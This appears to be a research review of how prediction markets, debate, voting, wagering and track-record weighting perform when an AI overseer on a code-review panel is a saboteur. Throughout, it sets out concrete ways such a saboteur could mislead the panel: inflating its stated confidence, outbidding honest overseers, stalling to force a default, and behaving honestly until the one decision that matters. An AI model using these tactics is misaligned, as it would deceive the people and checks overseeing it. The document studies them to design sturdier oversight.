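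Extra money made manipulation easier but wasn't essential. Deck and colleagues gave each manipulator four times as much cash as an honest trader. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, manipulators had no such advantage but still made prices much less reliable. Two of the eight traders were manipulators, so together they held a quarter of the money. A single saboteur among five equally funded overseers would hold a fifth.

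Honest traders can correct for manipulation much more easily if they know which way the manipulators want to move prices. In the 2006 experiment, they knew that the manipulators wanted high prices. Deck and colleagues' manipulators always wanted observers to choose the wrong outcome, so traders who didn't know the right outcome couldn't tell which way the manipulators would push prices. Choo and colleagues' honest traders didn't know which wrong policy the manipulators wanted either. Telling them that manipulators were present seems to have helped only a little, as the policy with the highest price was the right one 75% of the time when they were warned and 68% when they weren't.

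The overseers in the login example might guess that a saboteur would want the change approved, and so distrust purchases of "safe" shares. But they would then also discount the purchases of an honest overseer who had checked the code carefully and found nothing wrong. This distrust would help a saboteur who wanted to block a safe change.

Finally, traders need a reason to believe that the price is wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that Camerer's racetrack bettors may have broadly agreed on each horse's chances before the false bets, which would help explain why the odds recovered so quickly. Traders on Manifold often had little information besides the price itself, and a 5-point change looked plausible. In the laboratory, a student whose clue was wrong one time in three couldn't be confident that the price was wrong. An overseer who has found the login flaw and can demonstrate it has a much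 stronger reason to trade against the price, but will still need enough money to move it back.

### Markets compared with group discussion

Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*, compared a market with discussion when everybody was honest. They divided 227 people into groups that estimated the answers to ten factual questions, all of them percentages. Some groups met and talked, some traded in a market, and the rest shared estimates through one of two more structured methods. The overall differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The markets were less accurate than face-to-face meetings on three questions and more accurate on none.

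The task did not suit markets well because no participant had private information about the answer that trading could reveal. A market might have done better if each person had known something different, like five overseers who have each studied a different part of the login code.

Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu made the comparison most relevant to sabotage. They gave some participants a reason to manipulate the result and compared how well markets and communicating groups combined the participants' information. According to Choo and colleagues' summary, the markets did better, but both the participants and outside observers said they trusted the groups more. An organisation that let its staff choose between the two might therefore adopt the one that a saboteur can damage more.

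## Markets of AI traders and their direct comparison with debate

Maciejovsky and Budescu compared markets with discussion among people. In June 2026, Begin and colleagues made a similar comparison using language models. They ran a prediction market and a peer debate on the same questions and raised the share of saboteurs from one in ten to nine in ten.

### The market and the debate

Both groups had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. Each trial used 50 two-answer questions from TruthfulQA. The market followed the LMSR rules described earlier, with three rounds of trading and money carried over from one question to the next. The debate had two rounds. The saboteurs in both groups had instructions to work against whichever answer they believed to be true.

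The table gives the share of questions each group got right, with 95% margins of error. The market figures come from five trials and the debate figures from three.

| Honest agents | Saboteurs | Market | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 | −8.8 points |
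| 1 | 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 | −15.6 points |

As the number of saboteurs rose from one to nine, debate's score fell by 30 points and the market's by 8. Debate scored higher than the market with one saboteur or five. Begin and colleagues conclude that once saboteurs are in the majority, misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than honest agents can correct them. They also tested two saboteurs among ten agents, the same share as in the login example, but give exact figures only for the four mixtures above.

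### How firm the comparison is

Only the result with nine saboteurs is statistically clear. If each trial counts as one observation, the 15.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points. Debate's 6.4-point lead with one saboteur has a margin of about 7, so it could be due to chance, as could the gaps with five and eight saboteurs.

Small differences in set-up could also produce a 6-point lead. Begin and colleagues report that a single agent was right 70.2% of the time in the main comparison, but that a single agent's first answers were right 76.4% of the time in a separate test of whether an agent can improve its answers by revising them alone. They don't explain the difference. The debaters and the traders also worked from different instructions, and nobody knows how accurate the debaters were before they read one another's answers.

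How much one saboteur degrades debate is unknown because the study includes no debate among ten honest agents. The effect on the market is also uncertain, because its score with one saboteur has the same value and margin of error as one of the scores quoted for ten honest traders. This may be a coincidence, or the same result may appear under both descriptions.

Begin and colleagues also don't explain how they combined ten debaters' answers into one score. A majority vote, the most obvious method, fits the results poorly. If five honest agents faced five saboteurs who always supported the answer they believed to be wrong, and nobody changed their mind, each side would win half the time, because all ten form their beliefs in the same way. The group would then be right on 50% of questions, but the debate was right on 67.3%. The honest agents may have won some saboteurs over, the saboteurs may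 have strayed from their instructions, or the score may count only honest agents' answers. These explanations have very different implications for an organisation choosing a mechanism.

### What a plain vote might have scored

No group in the study simply voted, so the study can't show whether debating or trading did better than a vote. A rough estimate can partly fill this gap, assuming that agents are right 70.2% of the time, that their errors have a correlation of 0.70 (the value the study measured), and that their chance of being right varies between questions according to a beta distribution, as in the earlier voting examples. If saboteurs always vote against their own belief and a coin toss settles ties, a majority vote is right about 71% of the time with one saboteur, 50% with five and 29% with eight or nine.

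With one saboteur, the estimated score for a vote falls between the market's score and the debate's, and within the market's margin of error. With eight or nine saboteurs, both mechanisms did far better than the estimate, probably partly because the saboteurs were unreliable. If they had consistently reversed the answers an honest copy would give, their errors would have had a correlation of about −0.70 with the honest agents' errors and +0.70 with one another's, but Begin and colleagues measured −0.33 and +0.34. A real vote with these saboteurs would therefore have beaten the estimate too.

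Carrying money over between questions probably also helped the market when saboteurs were in the majority, but the reported scores are averages over all 50 questions, so they don't show how much. An organisation would get the same benefit only if it learned whether each code change was safe before the overseers traded on the next one.

Other comparisons from 2026 include voting but leave out markets. *The Consensus Trap* compares voting with debate and with round-robin writing. Carro and colleagues compare consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence. A test of voting, debate and markets with the same participants, questions and saboteurs would be straightforward to run. On questions with known answers, it would require little more than also counting the answers agents give before they debate or trade.

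### Saboteurs that stop betting

Begin and colleagues also claim that saboteurs in a market deter themselves. They argue that overturning a confident price takes too much money, so a saboteur that watches the price will decline to bet. In their test, a saboteur skipped its turn whenever the price of the true answer was above a threshold.

| Threshold | Bets skipped | Accuracy with eight saboteurs | Accuracy with nine saboteurs |
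|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| 0.40 | 87% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| 0.55 | 43% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| 0.65 | 44–46% | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 76.4% | 74.4% |

The gains are large, but they came from the experimenters' software cancelling the saboteurs' bets. The saboteurs had the same instructions as before and did not choose to hold back. The software also used the price of the true answer, and a saboteur without the answer key could only guess which answer that was. The test shows that a market recovers when something stops the saboteurs from trading about half the time.

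Each saboteur started with 100 dollars and could also afford to overturn the price. With *b* = 100, raising the wrong answer from 35 cents to 51 costs 28 dollars, and raising it from 10 cents to 51 costs 61. Honest traders could push the price back, but a saboteur who wants the login change approved would still have a good reason to make the trade, especially near the end.

The rule may even have turned some saboteurs into helpers. The price starts at 0.50, so with a threshold of 0.40, no saboteur could bet until honest traders had pushed the price of the true answer below 0.40. The saboteurs ran on the same model as those honest traders and probably often made the same mistake. They would then have bought the right answer because they thought it was wrong. That could explain why these markets scored higher than a single honest agent, but the margins of error are 4 to 8 points, so the difference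 could also be due to chance.

Begin and colleagues describe the effect as an upper bound. Their agents reported confidence of 90% to 100% however often they were right, so they made very large bets. The study didn't vary *b* or the traders' starting money, both of which affect the cost of sabotage.

### How often copies of a model are wrong together

The study's better-supported findings concern honest traders. The errors of ten honest copies had a correlation of 0.70, so together the copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies did not improve accuracy. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 honest traders were right between 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

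Across four small models from different developers, errors were less correlated between different models (0.40 on average) than between copies of the same model (0.68). Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Making the models' answers more random lowered it too, but the most random setting reduced accuracy by about 8 points compared with the usual setting.

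They attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that human or AI raters prefer. To test this, they compared the same models before and after direct preference optimisation, one such method. In Tulu 3, a family of openly available models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In a third pair it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model was barely better than chance, and a model that mostly guesses will make fairly independent errors.

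*Agreement Overstates Evidence* casts doubt on preference training as a general explanation. It trained three small models to judge pairs of answers, using a different method that rewards a model for its better responses. The correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This doesn't refute the Tulu result, because the training method and task were different and only a small add-on to each model was changed. But it means an organisation can't assume that avoiding one training method would give it independent overseers.

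### Stronger models from different companies

Most of these measurements come from small models, and more capable ones may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on 400 pairs of answers from a general benchmark. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the usual formula, the three together were worth 1.4 independent judges, the same as ten copies of Llama.

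On 300 pairs from a data set built for safety training, their correlation was 0.60. The majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%. Strong models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models from Google (0.40), so using a model from another company made little difference.

The errors of strong and weak models were only weakly correlated, at 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more errors, so on the general benchmark the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

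The benefit of mixing models varies with the task. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product information for online shops and found correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel of nine models never did meaningfully better than its best member, and on one task the majority was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best member.

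### What the correlations can and can't show

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This can't be compared with the 0.40 for right-or-wrong answers from different models, because each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answer about 50% to everything will have almost identical errors on this measure, since the outcome shifts both by the same amount.

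Models may also fail together just because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-analysed two large collections of test results with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. Much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But this method can hide real dependence. If all the models in a collection have the same blind spot, the questions they all miss will look hard. When Jo and colleagues added more varied models, correlations that had seemed to vanish came back.

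The reason overseers make the same mistakes matters a great deal to an organisation trying to improve its panel, even though it makes no difference to a majority vote. Replacing two overseers with another company's model might help if the login flaw falls in a blind spot left by one company's training, but it will not help much if the flaw is hard for anyone to see. Correlations between models' errors on code review could be quite different from those on TruthfulQA, because many models learn the misconceptions TruthfulQA tests from the same texts.

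### What this means for a panel with a saboteur

The table extends the earlier calculation for a majority vote on the login panel to stronger correlations. The values 0.4 and 0.7 are close to the correlations Begin and colleagues measured between different models and within a single model, respectively.

| Error correlation | Five honest overseers | Four honest overseers and a saboteur | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
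| 0 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 12.3 points |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 77.2% | 6.1 points |
| 0.7 | 80.7% | 78.0% | 2.7 points |

A panel of near-identical overseers loses very little to a saboteur because it is hardly better than a single overseer even without one. Begin and colleagues' market lost only 0 to 2.8 points with one saboteur in ten, possibly for the same reason, so it would be a mistake to credit the small loss entirely to the market.

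Reducing the correlation from 0.7 to 0.4 helps a voting panel of five only if the panel has no saboteur. In a debate, a different model might help more by noticing an error that the others share and explaining it, as the honest outsider did for the Llama panel.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the average correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. If three of five overseers tend to miss the same flaws in login code, the saboteur doesn't need to persuade anybody, and the panel's record on other code may not reveal the problem.

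### Traders with different information

The traders in Begin and colleagues' market had no private information, so the price had little to combine. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tests LMSR markets in which three AI traders each hold part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question. The questions had four levels of difficulty, depending on how far a trader had to reason about what the others' trades revealed.

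In the two easier versions, the typical market priced the right answer at almost 1. In the third the price was 0.73, and in the hardest it was 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Three more capable models, tested in April 2026, did better on all but the hardest version. On that version, they gave prices near 0.50 instead of prices that strongly favoured the wrong answer, which is an improvement for an organisation that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

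The experiment had no saboteur, but some markets opened at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5, as if somebody had manipulated the price before trading began. The different starting price had no detectable effect on average, although it mattered in the hardest version, where the traders had trouble working out the answer themselves. A saboteur could do more, since it could push the price again after the others had corrected it.

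In some markets, traders could also post public comments, but this didn't make prices more accurate. In 99% of those markets, the agents on average revealed less in public than they wrote in their private notes. An overseer that has found the login flaw has the same incentive to keep quiet until it has bought its shares. If it runs out of money before the price crosses the threshold, the others may never learn what it knew.

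### Market making with one adversary

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) uses the idea of a market price, but without a crowd of traders. One model predicts what a human will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. An adversary model then writes an argument to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction. The predictor updates, and the two models repeat the process until the prediction settles.

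For the login change, the predictor might start at a 90% chance that the reviewer will judge the change safe. The adversary can earn a large reward by pointing out the flaw. If the prediction falls to 10%, the adversary could earn another reward by arguing that the flaw is harmless, but only if the reviewer would believe it. A lie should therefore gain nothing in the end, because exposing it would again move the prediction sharply. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could still settle on a false answer if people find false arguments more convincing than true ones.

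The adversary must also care only about its next argument, because otherwise it could release its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each. A related weakness remains even if it doesn't plan ahead. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give an example in which one fact raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. An adviser that knows both earns more by revealing only the first. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the recipient inspect further information before deciding what the first piece is worth, but they describe their mechanism for overseeing AI as imperfect.

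Neither proposal includes a test against a saboteur. In Hubinger's scheme, everyone knows the adversary's job is to shift the prediction, so misleading arguments alone don't make it a saboteur. A real saboteur in that role could do more harm by saying nothing about the login flaw. It would give up its reward, but nobody else in the procedure is assigned to find the flaw.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version in *From Competition to Coordination*. The group includes most of the researchers behind the 2026 market study. The same model played both parts, and the predictor gave its own judgment instead of forecasting a human's. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or sooner if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, Qwen models' final judgments were on average 6 to 10 points more accurate than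 their first. GPT and Llama models mostly gained between 1 and 5 points, but both lost about 1 point on one of the ethics sets.

The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. This is very limited evidence about sabotage, because the paper assumes that both participants act in good faith and states that resistance to hostile behaviour remains unexplored. The trader did have a reason to mislead, since its task was to change the prediction even if it was right. But it had no fixed answer to argue for, and it would have argued for the truth whenever the predictor was wrong.

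### Letting models bet on their own forecasts

Wagering mechanisms keep the money and drop the trading. In Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model submits a probability and a wager, once, and the group's forecast is the average of the probabilities weighted by the wagers. After the outcome is known, model *i* receives

$$\pi_i = w_i\,(s_i - b_{-i} - c\,w_i),$$

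where *w* is its wager, *s* is the accuracy score of its forecast, *b* is a benchmark score based on the other models' forecasts, and *c* makes large wagers expensive. Since a model's own forecast affects only *s*, it maximises its expected payout by reporting what it really believes, whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the benchmark divided by 2*c*, or zero if it expects no advantage.

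Models can learn from experience how much to wager. In one test, Luo and colleagues gave one of eight copies of a medical model the abstract of a relevant research paper, and the other seven had to answer without it. The informed copy had learned to bet heavily and the others to bet almost nothing. Weighting the eight forecasts by these wagers gave the right answer 87.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% when they were averaged equally. A simple vote or a median would do badly here because only one copy had the evidence.

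Another test gave one of four different models a relevant abstract and a second model an irrelevant one. Wagering still improved accuracy, to about 81% compared with 75% for equal averaging. This test is the closest the experiments come to misinformation, and none of them included a saboteur. Luo and colleagues describe the mechanism as resistant to manipulation, but their proof assumes that participants want the largest payout.

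A saboteur could buy influence with a large wager. The group's forecast is an average weighted by money, like the market price in the earlier example with four honest overseers at 20% and a saboteur at 100%. The saboteur again needs 37.5% of the money to move the forecast to 50%, which is only $2.40 if the honest overseers wager $1 each.

The saboteur could outbid the other overseers especially easily if they ran on the same model and read the same code. Each would have reason to wager almost nothing, because it would not expect to forecast better than its copies. After losing a few decisions to the saboteur, they would learn that betting against it is profitable and wager more. But they could learn this only from changes whose safety somebody had checked, and the flawed login change might be among the first they judged.

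## Weighting or excluding participants by their record

In a wagering system or a market, an overseer that keeps making bad bets loses money and so loses influence. An organisation can add a similar penalty to a vote or debate by giving less weight to overseers that have often been wrong, or by removing them. Either way, somebody has to find out afterwards which judgments were right.

### Multiplicative weights

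The simplest method is the weighted majority algorithm, which Arora, Hazan and Kale explain in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012). Every overseer starts with a weight of 1, and the group adopts the answer whose supporters have the most total weight. Once the organisation knows the right answer, it multiplies the weight of each overseer who chose a wrong answer by 1 − η, where η is at most one half.

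Suppose η is one half and the five overseers judge three code changes, all unsafe. The saboteur votes "safe" each time. Each cell shows an overseer's weight and vote.

| Change | A | B | C | D | Saboteur | Total for "unsafe" | Total for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, unsafe | 1, unsafe | 1, unsafe | 1, safe | 1, safe | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 1, unsafe | 1, unsafe | 1, safe | 0.5, unsafe | 0.5, safe | 2.5 | 1.5 |
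| Third | 1, unsafe | 1, unsafe | 0.5, safe | 0.5, safe | 0.25, safe | 2 | 1.25 |

The weighted vote rejects the third change, which a plain vote would have approved by three votes to two. Afterwards the saboteur's weight is 0.125, and its share of the total weight has fallen from 20% to just under 5%.

Arora and colleagues prove that if some overseer makes *m* mistakes, a group of *n* makes at most

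$$2(1+\eta)\,m + \frac{2\ln n}{\eta}$$

mistakes. This holds however the overseers' errors are related, and even if all but one of them are saboteurs. But the guarantee is weak when nobody on the panel is very accurate. If the best of five overseers is wrong on 20 of 100 changes, even the most favourable η allows the group about 63 mistakes. Following one overseer at random, with probability proportional to weight, cuts the limit to about 31 on average. A plain majority with one saboteur makes only about 18 mistakes if honest errors are independent, so the algorithm's promise matters most when saboteurs are numerous or honest overseers tend to fail together.

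### How a market does the same with money

In a market, wealth takes the place of weight. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study traders who follow the Kelly criterion, which means betting the fraction of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. As in Smart and colleagues' model, the price is then a wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. After the outcome, each trader's wealth changes by the factor

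$$\frac{\text{probability the trader gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the market gave to what happened}}.$$

Suppose four honest overseers put the chance that a change is safe at 20%, the saboteur trades as if it were 90%, and all five have equal money. The price of "safe" is 0.34. When the change proves unsafe, each honest overseer's wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.66, or 1.21, and the saboteur's by 0.1/0.66, or 0.15. The saboteur's share of the money falls from 20% to 3%, and then to 0.4% after a second such change.

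The market reduces this saboteur's influence much faster than halving its weight would, because a wrong bet loses more money the more confident it is. A saboteur trading as if it were certain would lose everything on the first change. However, a trader can avoid these losses by staying out of the market until the change it cares about, whereas an overseer who must vote builds up a record on every change. If traders bet only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, money changes hands more slowly, so a saboteur that loses to them keeps its influence longer.

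Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the total error of a market of Kelly traders exceeds that of any one trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the money. For five traders who start with equal shares, this bound is about 1.6, however many changes they judge. Error here means the logarithmic penalty on the probabilities, not the number of wrong verdicts, so the two guarantees are not directly comparable.

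*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* shows that the LMSR's price formula works like one of these algorithms, with outcomes as the experts and trades as their gains or losses. The price doesn't depend on who made each trade, so a proven liar's dollar moves it as far as anybody else's. The liar loses influence only by losing money from one question to the next, as in Begin and colleagues' market.

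### Credibility scores for teams of language models

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, applied multiplicative updates to teams of five language models. Each member starts with a credibility score such as 0.5. After every question, a judge model grades the team's answer from −1 to 1, using a reference answer where there is one, and estimates how much each member contributed to it. The new score is

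$$c_{\text{new}} = c_{\text{old}}\,(1+\eta\, k\, r),$$

where *r* is the grade and *k* is the member's share of the contribution. A coordinator model reads the members' answers along with their scores and writes the final answer.

The update rewards members for contributing to a good team answer rather than for being right themselves. A saboteur with some influence on a correct answer therefore gains credibility, and an honest member can lose some when the others overrule it. The scores also change slowly. For example, with η at 0.1, the score of a member responsible for a fifth of every wrong answer would halve after about 34 wrong answers.

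The main experiments put three saboteurs in each team. The table shows accuracy when each member could exchange messages with a few randomly chosen others. "Without" means the coordinator did not see the scores.

| Model | School arithmetic, without | With | Multiple-choice mathematics, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% | 47.5% | 20.5% | 35.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
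| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% | 75.5% | 17.5% | 43.0% |

Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of saboteurs from one to four on the multiple-choice questions. Accuracy with the scores stayed within 2 points of 31%, while no other method exceeded 24%. However, 31% is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The comparison also doesn't include an all-honest team, so it doesn't show how much the saboteurs lowered accuracy.

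A plain majority vote beat the credibility scores on school arithmetic, even when most of the participants were saboteurs. Some saboteurs switched to the right answer during the discussion, which helped the vote. The judge also made mistakes about who had contributed what, which distorted the scores. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 54%.

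The judge did worst on code, the task closest to the login example. It could consult a reference solution and tests, but it gave full marks to many programs that did not work. On 50 programming questions, the scored teams were right 12% or 16% of the time, depending on who could talk to whom, while a single Llama model was right 32% of the time before any discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a stronger judge is available, giving it the task directly might be better.

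### Confidence in place of a record

An organisation with no record of its overseers' past performance could ask each one how sure it is. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break ties.

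Six of the seven agents were "malicious". In one version, a small classifier estimated each agent's confidence from its internal activity. When every agent could talk to every other, final accuracy was 100% on both arithmetic and a safety test, although only one agent in seven started with the right answer. When agents stated their own confidence, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on arithmetic but only from 26% to 30% on the safety test.

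The malicious agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 alongside GPT-4o mini, and none was trying to mislead. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models tended to get them wrong. The experiment shows that confidence can identify the most capable agent on such questions, but it provides little evidence about saboteurs.

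A saboteur can lie about its confidence, and the lie is especially effective when the confidences behind each answer are averaged. If four honest overseers call the login change unsafe with 90% confidence and the saboteur calls it safe with 100%, "safe" wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If the confidences were added instead, "unsafe" would win by 3.6 to 1.0. An organisation that runs all the models could instead use the classifier, which a saboteur can't influence just by stating a higher number. But the classifier learned to recognise ordinary mistakes and might not recognise a deliberate lie.

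Lee, Yun and colleagues raised this objection in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (May 2026) and proposed that receivers judge confidence for themselves. Each agent scores its own answer and every answer it receives. It then discards up to a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. This resembles a truncated mean that drops reports only from the bottom, with each participant deciding which to drop.

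The comparison used seven agents, three discards and six rounds. The first four tests had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one saboteur that always claimed 100% confidence. The last had four honest agents and three saboteurs. The table shows how often the majority of all seven was right when all the agents could talk to each other.

| Questions | Strong honest model | Stated confidence | Receivers judge |
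|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 43% | 80% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 17% | 83% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Qwen3 4B | 47% | 74% |
| 2025 AIME competition | Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0% | 77% |
| 2025 HMMT competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% |

One agent lying about its confidence ruined the first method. The second held up far better, but the table doesn't show that it beats a plain vote. On the HMMT problems, all four honest agents had every answer right before the discussion, so a majority vote among the seven agents would have scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion lowered accuracy to 93%. The discussion also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote.

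The saboteurs in these tests repeated a weaker model's answers and did not tailor arguments to the receivers. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident agent may score correct answers low and discard them. For example, an overseer who has missed the login flaw might discard the one message that describes it.

### Agreement without truth, and no agreement at all

Methods like these borrow from research on fault-tolerant agreement. The classical result is that if messages are unsigned, agreement is only guaranteed when fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Suppose A, B and C are overseers, and A tells the other two to reject a change. C, a saboteur, tells B that A said to approve it. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave them different instructions. If honest overseers always believe A, then a dishonest A can make B and C do opposite things by telling B to reject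 and C to approve.

A fourth overseer solves the problem. If A announces a verdict and B, C and D tell one another what they heard, each can follow the majority of the three reports. If one of them lies about what it heard, the other two outvote it. If A is the liar, B, C and D still have the same three reports and reach the same decision. Three overseers are enough if they sign their verdicts, because C can then no longer misquote A.

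This bound is for a guarantee against every possible deception. Zheng and colleagues describe surviving six faulty agents out of seven as far beyond it, but their agents only made mistakes. The bound also concerns only agreement, and participants can agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but did not try to define a bad plan. They reasoned that under majority voting the traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. With code, one of the two verdicts is bad even when the honest overseers are evenly split, and the saboteur can then cast the deciding vote for it.

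Groups can also fail to agree on anything. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of language models to settle on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. They had up to 50 rounds, and a run ended early if two-thirds of the group voted to stop. The run succeeded if the honest agents then all held the same number and one of them had proposed that number at the start.

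Without any saboteur, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3 14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Telling the Qwen3 14B agents that saboteurs might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. The warning that protected accuracy in Becker and colleagues' debates may therefore make it harder for a group to reach agreement.

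Adding one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents reduced success further, and most failures came from running out of time. The stopping rule made it easier for saboteurs to cause these timeouts. With four saboteurs in a group of twelve, stopping required eight votes, so every honest agent had to vote to stop if the saboteurs refused. Groups rarely agreed on an invalid number, but this is weak evidence that saboteurs can't steer a group, because their assigned goal was to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number.

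A saboteur may want delay. If the login change repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, every extra day of discussion helps the attackers. Lamport and colleagues dealt with a silent commander by having everyone retreat if no order arrived. An organisation also needs a default for when time runs out, and a saboteur who prefers that default can get it by prolonging the discussion. A secret vote with a deadline avoids this problem because the organisation can count the ballots it has received by then.

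### Finding and removing the saboteur

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to groups of five honest ones and tested them on ten sets of questions. Performance fell by an average of about 7% on reasoning and 8% on safety. The losses were greatest when a program chose one model to answer each question. Averaged across tasks, the worst-case loss was 35% with that method and about 5% in debates.

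They then tried two ways of finding the malicious model in debates. Either the models voted on which members looked suspicious, or an outside supervisor scored everyone's first answers and removed the lowest scorers. These defences restored about 95% of the original performance on average, and the supervisor did somewhat better than the vote. They restored the least on safety questions, about 89% on average and about 75% in the worst case.

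Restored performance does not show that the supervisor removed the malicious model. In one type of group, accuracy on programming problems was 64% with only honest models, 56% with a malicious one and 88% after the supervisor intervened. Since accuracy rose above that of the all-honest group, the supervisor must have done more than undo the sabotage, probably by also removing honest models that were bad at programming. A fairer comparison would give the all-honest group the same supervisor.

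In the earlier voting example with four honest overseers and a saboteur, removing the saboteur raises the majority's accuracy from 81.9% to 89.6%, but removing an honest overseer by mistake lowers it to 70.4%. Because the loss is larger than the gain, the organisation should exclude its main suspect only if it is at least 60% sure that the suspect is the saboteur.

A longer record can reduce the risk of a mistake. In *To trust or not to trust* (2025), a system removed any agent whose messages had broken its trust rules in more than 80% of the last 20 queries. It caught every persistent attacker and removed no honest agent from groups without attackers. But an agent could break the rules in 16 of every 20 queries without being removed, and a saboteur who cares only about the login change needs to break them only once.

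### What a record misses

A record builds up slowly if the organisation can check only a few answers. If it audits one change in ten, the three updates in the first example take about 30 changes. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) instead starts with ten test questions and sets each agent's trust to the square of its accuracy. An honest overseer that is right 80% of the time would typically get a trust of 0.64, but about one time in eight it would answer six or fewer correctly and get 0.36 or less. A saboteur that can answer all ten correctly would get 1, and alongside four honest overseers at 0.64 it would start with 28% of the total weight, rather than the 20% it would have under equal weighting. Another version updates trust on a random fifth of the later questions, which makes lying riskier if the saboteur can't tell which ones will count.

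When nobody knows the answer, a system may score participants by how often they agree with the group. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) does this, on the assumption that final decisions reflect an honest majority. The only overseer to find a flaw then looks like a saboteur. If each disagreement with the group halves an overseer's weight, one that alone notices three hidden flaws is left with an eighth of its weight, while a saboteur that voted with the majority keeps its full weight.

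Even accurate records can favour a saboteur. Suppose a tenth of all changes are unsafe and honest overseers are right 80% of the time. A saboteur that always votes "safe" is right 90% of the time. If η is 0.1 and every answer is known, the saboteur's share of the weight grows from 20% to about 42% after 100 typical changes, and after about 130 it outweighs the four honest overseers together. The mistake guarantee still holds, but it is based on the most accurate participant, which is now the saboteur.

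Penalising mistakes according to the harm they do helps, and Arora and colleagues describe a general version of the algorithm that allows this. If approving an unsafe change is penalised ten times as heavily as blocking a safe one, the same saboteur's share falls to about 11% after 100 changes. But a more careful saboteur would vote honestly on every change except the one that matters, so its earlier votes would not distinguish it from an honest overseer.

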